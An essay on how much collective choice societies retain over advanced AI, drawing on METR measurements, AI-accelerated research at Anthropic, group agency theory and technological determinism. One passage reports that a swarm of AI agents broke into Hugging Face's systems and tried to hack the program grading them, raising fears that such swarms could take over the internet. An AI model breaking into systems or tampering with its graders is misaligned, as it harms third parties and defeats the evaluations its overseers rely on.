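# How Much Collective Choice Remains over the Course of Advanced AI

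## Advanced AI, who builds it and how fast it is moving

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. General-purpose means that the same model drafts contracts, finds faults in software, works on open problems in mathematics and operates other programs. In 2026 a small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can build such a model. What they build, and how soon, affects employment, military power and public safety everywhere, including in the many countries that have no frontier company. Whether societies can still choose the course of this technology is a political question, but the answer depends on technical facts about how companies make the models and how quickly the models are changing.

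### How a company makes a model

An AI model of this kind is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. In the first stage, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good score. This stage requires a way to score the results, and progress has been fastest where results are easy to check. A computer can check whether a program runs, for example, but nobody has an automatic check for whether a research question was worth asking.

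Data is the material a model learns from. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run models. Algorithms are the methods used to train and run them, and better methods get more capability out of the same chips. Scaling laws are observed patterns linking more computing power to greater capability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says there is over a decade of evidence for them, but this doesn't guarantee that the patterns will continue.

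Most American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so anyone with the necessary hardware can run or alter it. The developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company that keeps its weights secret can cut off a customer by closing their account. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strong models, and OpenAI published those of a smaller model in 2025.

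### Who builds them

The main American developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM).

All of them depend on other companies and on governments. Chip makers, above all Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, design and manufacture the processors. Cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft build data centres and rent out the computing power, often to AI companies in which they have invested. Governments fund research, buy the models, write rules for them and decide which chips may cross their borders.

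### When AI does the research

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how this happened at the company. Until 2023, people wrote the code. Staff then began copying in short snippets from early chatbots. From 2025, coding agents, which are models that can act on a computer as well as answer questions, edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents ran the code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. The endpoint of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human work. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

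By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the amount of code rather than its value. A more informative test has a fixed goal: Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

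Anthropic also gave agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and as a company that sells AI, it has a commercial incentive to show that its AI is useful.

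In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) describes how AI progress could feed on itself. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn yields a more capable model. Any of these links may turn out weak. Extra labour helps little if chips are scarce and every idea needs an experiment that uses a lot of compute, and each new idea tends to take more work to find than the last. With a fixed stock of compute, progress accelerates by itself only if the loop is strong enough to overcome these obstacles. Davidson thinks this is more likely than before, but still far from inevitable.

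The speed of AI development matters for collective choice because collective decisions take time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. At that pace, a parliament that needs three years to pass a law would be regulating models several generations newer than the ones it had studied. Scientific American reported that Anthropic, itself an AI developer, would like the world to have the option of slowing down.

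### Measuring the pace

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the pace, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it there in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

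p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon still can't do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidy and self-contained, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

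From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. The pace has since quickened, and Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. Doubling every seven months means growing a little over threefold in a year, while doubling every four months means growing eightfold. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

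Measurements at the long end of the scale are less certain. In January METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. By May the best models had exceeded the range of the task set, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, and some that require judgement, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of its own but cautions that they are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

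### The assessment at Anthropic

Outsiders can test public models, but it is harder for them to see whether AI is speeding up AI research, because companies hold the evidence and use unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on rare access to a company's internal evidence. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

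METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of METR's evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. On that scale, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could attribute the whole change to a single jump.

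METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The acceleration is still some way short of recursive self-improvement. METR reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

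Readers have to take most of this on METR's word. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is respectable but awkward, because the facts the public would need to judge the speed of development would also help rivals go faster. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capability and safety work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

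In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public could not read this until nearly four months after 15 July, about as long as the time horizon takes to double.

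### What the acceleration implies

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the researchers' own work. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability grows with "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two factors add. If overall progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve at more than twice their old rate, or at three times that rate if the two factors had contributed equally before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

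Algorithmic progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple Cobb–Douglas model, the rate of discovery is proportional to labour^½ × compute^½, so speeding it up k-fold without extra compute takes k² times the labour. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Sustaining that pace as easy ideas run out takes still more, and Cotra's estimate is close to tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. The exponents are assumptions, however, and the multiple is smaller if labour matters more than experiments.

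In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think it likely that at some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by the best human team without AI. Previously, the one who expected this soonest gave even odds of it happening before 2029. Their earlier forecasts were not very firmly grounded, since one partly redacted document changed them this much.

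Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers the best counter-evidence, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. Naam found that the task lengths forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. This seriously undermines the use of time horizons to describe real work. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the benchmarks at the same pace, it would trail them by about twenty months. Naam finds the gap widening, which would make the lag longer, perhaps much longer. Even so, the benchmarks seem to exaggerate AI's current abilities more than they exaggerate how soon institutions will have to deal with them.

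### A doubling and a statute

Amodei writes that the US Congress can take "several years" to act. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, an interval long enough for ten doublings at one every four months. California passed SB 53, its 2025 AI transparency law, in about nine months, but only after the governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before. Treaties tend to be slower. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, after more than a decade of negotiation, and it took effect in 1997. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was quick by diplomatic standards, but it still took about two years from the start of formal talks to its entry into force, long enough for six doublings.

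Legislators who wait for settled evidence will be acting on evidence that is out of date. A well-drafted law can still cover models that did not exist when legislators wrote it, and a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't mean the danger has doubled.

The choice concerns four aspects of AI's trajectory. The first is speed, or how quickly capability grows and whether anyone can slow it. The second is direction, or which abilities developers pursue and for what uses. Training models hardest on code, because code is easy to grade, is already a choice of direction, and nobody voted on it. The third is limits on what any developer may build or release. The fourth is who owns the models, collects the income and commands whatever power comes with them. The question is whether any procedure that binds or coordinates many actors can still settle these matters, or whether a few companies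 and two governments will settle them by continuing as they are.

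## What it means for a society to choose the course of a technology

A society chooses the course of a technology, or makes a collective choice about it, when it uses a procedure that binds or coordinates many actors to select one feasible trajectory over another. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage. When people say that society chose the car or the smartphone, they mostly mean that many people bought one. No society used such a procedure to decide between a world with smartphones and a world without them.

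A society can choose the course of a technology only if more than one course is feasible, it has a procedure for choosing one, someone can carry out that choice, and people can revise it when the evidence changes.

### Feasibility, selection, execution and revision

Whether an option is feasible depends on physics, money, and how people outside the decision-making procedure will react. A parliament that votes for a model with no errors has not chosen a course for the technology, because nobody knows how to build such a model.

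Beliefs about what is feasible matter too. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifestos from MIRI, a research institute that fears superhuman AI will wipe out humanity; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and DAIR, an institute concerned with the harms AI already does. They conclude that all three present the technology's course as predetermined, which narrows the options that officials consider. That seems too strong, because by their own account MIRI wants an international halt or strict limits and DAIR holds that people can refuse harmful systems. Neither position makes sense if the course is fixed. The weaker claim still holds that officials who believe there is no alternative won't look for one.

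Selection requires that the outcome depend on the procedure, so that a different vote, ruling or negotiated agreement would have led to a different trajectory. A summit that endorses what every company already planned to do does not meet this requirement, however many governments sign. Execution requires legal powers, staff and information. For example, a limit on the compute used in a training run cannot be enforced unless inspectors can find the chips.

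Revision matters because early decisions are likely to be partly wrong. A technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, gives an example from the 1990s. The United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. LawAI calls this failure "governance misspecification", in which a law targets a stand-in for the danger and the stand-in stops matching it over time. Officials could easily change the number, but they needed to reconsider whether a fixed number was the right target at all.

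Revision can also be too easy. If a company can get a limit lifted with a month of lobbying, society hardly chose that limit. The condition is about revising limits when the evidence changes, so a revision procedure needs some way to distinguish new evidence from changes in pressure.

### Influence, forecasts, control and legitimacy

Many people influence AI without choosing its course. A million customers who each buy the best coding model push developers towards code, though none of them chose that direction and no vote among them could reverse it. Lobbyists and journalists influence AI more deliberately, but they do it by swaying other people's decisions, which can only work if someone's decision settles the course.

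The forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows things down. Their forecast therefore leaves open whether anybody could. It's easy to mistake "this will probably happen" for "nothing else can happen", particularly when the forecaster has already accounted for the likelihood that governments do nothing.

Engineers use "control" differently, to mean the ability to correct a particular AI system or switch it off. A company could have perfect control of this kind over its models while the public had no control over the company. Obedient models might even make the public's position worse, since they would add to the power of whoever gave the orders.

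Legitimacy concerns whether those who decide have the right to do so. If the heads of the leading companies privately agreed to halve the pace of development, and kept to it, the choice would be effective but unauthorised. A parliament that passes a strict AI law and then hires no inspectors has made an authorised choice with no effect. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) argues for examining capacity and legitimacy together while keeping them distinct, because an index that let strength in one offset weakness in the other would hide the difference. The four conditions above cover only capacity, so a dictatorship could meet all of them.

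### Who "we" are

Talk of what "we" should do about AI assumes an agent that could do it, and it is often unclear whether there is one. The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that some groups, such as companies, churches and states, are genuine agents over and above the people in them. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives three conditions for being such an agent. The group must have states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as goals, and it must be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A chip maker that expects demand to double, wants the profit and builds a factory meets all three.

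The argument for taking this literally has two premises. First, social scientists cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do without treating them as agents, as economists do with firms and scholars of the Cold War did with the United States and the Soviet Union. Second, if explaining a thing's behaviour requires attributing a property to it, that is a provisional reason to think it has the property. A sceptic can reject the second premise and call group agency a useful fiction. The disagreement matters little here, because the question is whether a group can hold a position and act on it.

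That takes more organisation than one might expect. Suppose a commission of three will delay a new model only if the model is dangerous and a delay would help.

| Member | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay help? | Delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The commission is inconsistent even though each of its members is consistent. A majority believes the model is dangerous, and a majority believes a delay would help, but a majority also votes against the delay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The commission can escape it by voting only on the two reasons and accepting what follows, or by voting only on the delay and giving no reasons. The first rule delays the model and the second releases it, although the three members hold the same opinions in both cases. So there isn't always a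 will of the people that a good enough poll would find, because the procedure sometimes partly creates it.

List counts firms, courts and states as group agents, but not pedestrians on a street, workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. The strikers and villagers act together, but only the individuals are agents. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall. The United States can therefore be an agent even while its president, Congress and state governments fight over AI.

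Humanity is not a group agent in List's sense. It has no settled beliefs or goals and no means of acting, so the statement "humanity should slow AI down" doesn't assign the task to anyone unless it names the bodies that would do it. But people can make a collective choice without forming a group agent. Villagers, for example, can agree on a fishing limit and enforce it. They need a procedure to do this, and forming a group agent is only one way to have one.

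### Coordination without a centre

Conventions coordinate people without anyone in charge. Drivers keep to one side of the road because other drivers do, and no driver gains by switching. Markets coordinate through prices. If chips ran short, training would cost more and AI progress would probably slow, but nobody would have chosen the slower pace, and nobody could decide to keep it once the shortage ended.

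The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied more deliberate arrangements than either, which she called polycentric systems. In these, many formally independent bodies make rules within their own domains while taking account of one another. The standard theory of collective action predicts that nobody will give anything up for a shared benefit unless an outside authority forces them to. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) argues that surprisingly many small and medium-sized groups do cooperate, especially where people can earn a reputation for keeping their word and believe that most others are complying. In laboratory experiments, anonymous players overuse a shared resource, but they overuse it less when they are allowed to talk to one another.

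Ostrom applied this to the climate. Ten American states had set up a joint scheme to cut carbon emissions from power stations by 10% by 2018, and the mayors of more than a thousand American cities had pledged cuts of at least 5% from 1990 levels, without waiting for a global treaty. She also described the problems with such efforts. Factories can move to places with laxer rules, which economists call leakage. Policies that differ from place to place make it costly to develop new technology. In a study of 93 randomly chosen carbon-credit projects, most of the consultants who certified the savings lacked the knowledge to do so. Some firms seem to have produced a waste gas mainly for the credits they could earn by destroying it. Some emitters contribute nothing. Ostrom wrote that such systems are "not a panacea", and she still thought a treaty vital.

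*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that spreading decision rights over many centres can succeed where a single planning centre fails, because central schemes suppress practical local knowledge. The argument is persuasive about AI's direction and use, but much less so about its speed. Hospital staff, for example, know things about how a diagnostic model is used on their wards that no ministry will know.

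Total emissions are the sum of what each city emits, so every city that cuts helps a little whatever the others do, and many small pledges can add up to a real cut. The frontier of AI is closer to a maximum, because the most capable developer sets it. If four of five leading developers slow down and the one in front does not, the frontier keeps moving at the leader's pace, although that pace would slow somewhat because developers learn from one another. Pledges from everyone except the leader may therefore do very little to slow the frontier.

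A company can choose a speed limit for itself, and a state can choose one for the developers within its reach. Several states can choose one together without merging into a single agent if they share a rule and a way to check it, as the ten states in the joint carbon scheme did. Mayors with separate pledges are in a weaker position because they can move in the same direction without agreeing on a pace. A market can only drift towards a slower pace. A convention might help keep a limit in place once it exists, but it is a poor way to create one if each developer expects to gain by going faster than the rest.

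### Whether anyone can change course

Tran focuses mainly on revision. Based on a review of 72 works, Tran proposes five conditions for "collective learning capacity". Institutions must recognise and retain relevant knowledge, pass it on to one another, protect people who raise serious challenges, authorise corrections and keep a workable alternative available.

"Authoritative corrigibility" is an institution's capacity to connect a well-supported challenge to a decision that can change what happens. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to someone responsible, a reasoned answer that others can review, and the power to act on it. A body that reviews a system and decides to keep it may well have this capacity, provided it documents its reasons and can reopen the decision, but an advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control the contracts does not. "Retained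 option value" is the practical ability to change course after the money is spent, for example by switching suppliers or returning to a simpler method.

Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. One has a committee that can suspend an AI system, but no safe way to treat patients without it. The other could switch systems easily, but nobody there has a duty to consider a complaint. Neither hospital can really change course, because each lacks either the authority or the option, though both look fine on paper. For the same reason, Tran gives little weight to a list of alternative vendors or a termination clause in a contract, and more to a migration that somebody has tested.

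Evidence of this better kind is scarce. The International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness for 2023 gives the United States about 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64, which reveals nothing about whether a ministry in any of them could leave its supplier. Tran admits that the published indicators leave correction and feasible exit "largely unmeasured", and offers an equation that helps to show why:

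dC/dt = χI − D

C is the capability an institution has retained. I is the rate at which new opportunities to build capability arrive, and χ is the fraction of those opportunities the institution converts into lasting capability. D is the rate at which it loses capability, for example when experts leave. National statistics on research spending or broadband provide some information about I at best. Two countries with identical statistics could have quite different values of χ and D, and Tran estimates neither for any country.

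The review acknowledges that nobody has tested whether all five conditions are necessary. Its examples come mostly from public bodies that buy AI, so they give weak support for applying the conditions to the whole trajectory of AI. For example, nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release, while a hospital that buys an AI system can sometimes go back to its old method.

### Three test cases

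A state might build its own data centre to run its public services but depend on one foreign company for the software. It would have clear legal authority, and its parliament could vote to leave the company at any time. To carry out the vote, as Tran describes, officials would have to rewrite applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace the identity and monitoring systems, rebuild whatever they had fine-tuned and retrain the staff, all without interrupting the services. If they couldn't, both execution and revision would fail. Choosing where its computers stand may help the state protect privacy, but it doesn't give the state much say over the course of the technology. Running an open-weight model would help, since the supplier couldn't switch it off, but the state would still need chips from somebody. A domestic supplier might not be easier to leave either.

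A strict law that drives development abroad is a harder case because the law works at home. Parliament selects a limit, officials enforce it and no forbidden training run takes place on national soil. Suppose the law stops a hundred training runs, but sixty of them take place in another country instead. If these were tonnes of carbon, the law would have achieved 40% of what it appeared to achieve. But if the most advanced run was among the sixty, the law may have done almost nothing to slow frontier AI, and it may have moved that run to a place with weaker oversight. The law is still a collective choice about limits within the country, but not about the speed of development. How much development would actually leave is an empirical question, and Ostrom says only that climate rules may have moved some production. A law that applies to every model on sale in a large market, wherever it was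 trained, should drive less development abroad than one that applies only to training at home, because developers cannot avoid it by moving their data centres.

The last case is a referendum on an AI system that a country already cannot do without. Even if the vote is fair, "no" is not a feasible option if hospitals and tax offices have let their old methods lapse. Voters can only ratify what has happened or demand something that nobody can deliver. An alternative that is impossible this year may be possible in ten years if somebody pays to build it. Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, when it already had six working reactors. All three proposals on the ballot would have ended nuclear power eventually, and parliament set 2010 as the date. It later dropped the date, and in 2010 it voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Six of the country's twelve reactors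 are still running. This could be a failure of execution, in which the choice came too late to be carried out, or revision working as it should, in which a later parliament weighed new evidence about the climate and changed its mind. To tell which it was, one would need to know whether Sweden could have closed the reactors on time had it still wanted to.

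## Whether technological development can be held back

A public vote on AI would be pointless if nobody could slow or redirect the technology. Many people who build AI have believed that nobody could. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling for a slower pace. His change of mind doesn't settle whether AI can be slowed, because the argument he gave in January is much older than AI and many people still accept it.

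### The argument from inevitability

The argument has five steps:

1. AI is enormously valuable, both commercially and militarily.
2. The recipe is simple, or at least simple enough that many developers will find it.
3. If one developer doesn't build it, another will.
4. Whoever abstains loses money and power to those who carry on.
5. So abstaining changes nothing.

Amodei makes the strongest claim about the second step. He writes that powerful AI can "almost be said to emerge spontaneously" from data and raw computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. On the third step, he argues that if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries holds back, by agreement or by law, he expects authoritarian countries to keep going, and he can't see how anyone would persuade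 them to stop when nobody could enforce a deal with them.

Few people dispute that AI is valuable. The claim about the recipe is more doubtful, because even a simple recipe may require scarce resources. In the same essay, Amodei proposes denying authoritarian states chips and the equipment that makes them. He thinks this would delay them by a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully. The plan can work only if computing power is scarce and a few suppliers control it, in which case knowing the recipe isn't enough to build AI.

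The third step may be true of each developer and false of all of them together. Suppose five developers work independently, each with the same steady chance of succeeding in any given month, and each would need five years on average if it worked alone. The average wait until the first success is

T = τ / n

where τ is the five years and n is the number of developers still working. With all five at work, the wait is one year. If one drops out, it is fifteen months, so that developer has given up its place for a delay of three months. If four drop out, it is five years. Real developers learn from one another and are not equally good, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they show why an engineer at one company can correctly believe that resigning would achieve little, even though a joint decision would achieve a lot. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*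 (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety staff, on colleagues who feel trapped in this way. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

The argument that nobody can slow AI because no single company can holds only if at least one capable developer would refuse any deal. For Amodei, those developers are authoritarian governments. Whether they would refuse depends on their interests and on what others could verify.

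The fourth step assumes that getting there first counts as winning, which is doubtful if the winner can't control what it has built. The fifth doesn't follow from the other four. If abstaining hands the lead to a rival, it changes who holds the results, and Amodei clearly thinks it matters whether that is a democracy or an autocracy. A delay of a few years is also a change if somebody uses the time. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that no single actor can ensure that nobody ever builds advanced AI.

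### Amodei's change of mind

In May, between the two essays, another Anthropic co-founder, Clark (2026), still treated slowing down as hypothetical. He wrote in *Import AI 458* about what would follow "if it was possible to elegantly slow the development of this technology".

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed a plan that starts with placing outside evaluators inside each company. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading the agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

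Both are reasons to think slowing down is worthwhile, but neither answers the objection Amodei made in January, that rivals would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. An alarming incident might make rivals more willing to talk, but he promises little on this point and asks for coordination with authoritarian governments only as far as it is possible. He now believes that the American lead is large enough to allow some slowing without losing it, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is a real shift from January, when he allowed for only "a slight moderation", but it is a shift of degree. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

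Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about the pause. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably needs an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Under this plan, negotiators would find out whether a rival will refuse every deal, whereas the inevitability argument assumes it will.

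Other industry leaders welcomed the September essay, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A front-runner has an interest in everyone slowing down together. The January claim deserves the same suspicion, since an AI company also benefits when the public believes nobody can slow AI development.

### Theories of technological change

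Long before AI, historians and sociologists argued about whether technological development is inevitable. Technological determinism is the view that technology drives history. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still matters most.

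Both kinds of determinism combine a claim about where technology comes from with a claim about what it does to people. Only the first bears on whether anyone can hold AI back, since someone could believe that AI will transform every society and also that governments can decide when. The best evidence for the first claim is that different people often invent the same thing at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed US patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. This evidence is less persuasive for a technology that takes billions of dollars and a large share of the world's best chips, because far fewer people are in a position to invent it.

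The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), described how competition between societies can give technological development a direction without machines having a will of their own. Societies adopt different technologies for many reasons. Those whose technology makes them richer or stronger then conquer the others, outcompete them or frighten them into copying. Each society makes real choices, but over a long period the survivors end up alike. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism. It implies that scholars can correctly find contingency in one laboratory's work and a direction over centuries.

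Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* makes a related argument about the adoption of technology. Most states use technology that somebody else invented, and when competition between states is more intense, leaders do more to speed up adoption because they fear attack or coercion. Japan is an example of what happens without such pressure. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. Historians dispute how complete the ban was, but Japan could neglect its guns while it faced no serious foreign threat, and it rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Dafoe's mechanism therefore depends on competition, and it should be weak where a technology gives little advantage or where rivals have found a way to limit their competition.

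Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, proposed a theory of technological momentum. People can steer a young technology fairly easily. As it grows, it gains factories, specialised workers, investors and customers who have arranged their lives around it, and all of these make it harder to change. This momentum can be very strong, but it comes from people who stand to lose from change, and other people can sometimes outvote them or buy them out.

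Scholars of social shaping, a school named after a 1985 collection edited by Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, emphasise the choices people make about a technology's design. In one chapter of the collection, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains why refrigerators hum. Gas refrigerators were silent and had few moving parts, but General Electric and other large firms invested in electric ones, which came to dominate the market. People were probably always going to have refrigerators, but business decisions determined which kind they got.

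The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička discusses, compares inventing a technology to opening a door, which people can then decide whether to go through. For frontier AI, Dafoe's mechanism is the most serious obstacle to slowing down, because the United States and China are competing and both expect AI to make them stronger. The mechanism has much less bearing on the direction of development, since military rivalry doesn't require companies to build, for example, chatbots that flatter lonely teenagers.

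### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, divides the dilemma into an information problem and a power problem. People don't know what harm a new technology will do, and by the time they find out, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1921, for example, engineers at General Motors discovered that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. By the time researchers had good evidence of what low levels of lead did to children, oil companies and carmakers had designed their refineries and engines around it. The United States started phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and finished in 1996.

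Fast progress makes it harder both to learn a technology's effects in time and to correct them later. A study of how AI tutors affect children over five years takes five years, however quickly the tutors improve, and by then it describes a product that nobody uses. Meanwhile, people come to depend on the technology sooner. Society can make an informed and manageable correction only after the evidence is good enough and before the technology is too entrenched. Rapid adoption speeds up entrenchment but does little to speed up the evidence. If the technology becomes too entrenched before the evidence is good enough, society never gets the chance to make such a correction.

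Amodei's essays contain an example of each problem. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026, by contrast, a "gold mine of insight". But in January 2026 he also described how entrenched the industry had become. Data centres already accounted for a substantial part of American economic growth, which tied the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones, and even the simplest safety measures struggled to pass because trillions of dollars a year were at stake.

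Collingridge wanted developers to proceed in small steps, keep their designs flexible and spread decisions among many people, so that mistakes would be easy to find and correct. He did not conclude that society should forbid anything new until its makers prove it harmless. His reasoning makes a fairly strong case for longer gaps between generations of AI models. The approach works less well if the first serious mistake could be catastrophic, because people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them.

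### Believing that there is no choice

The belief that nobody can change the course of AI can help make itself true. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail.

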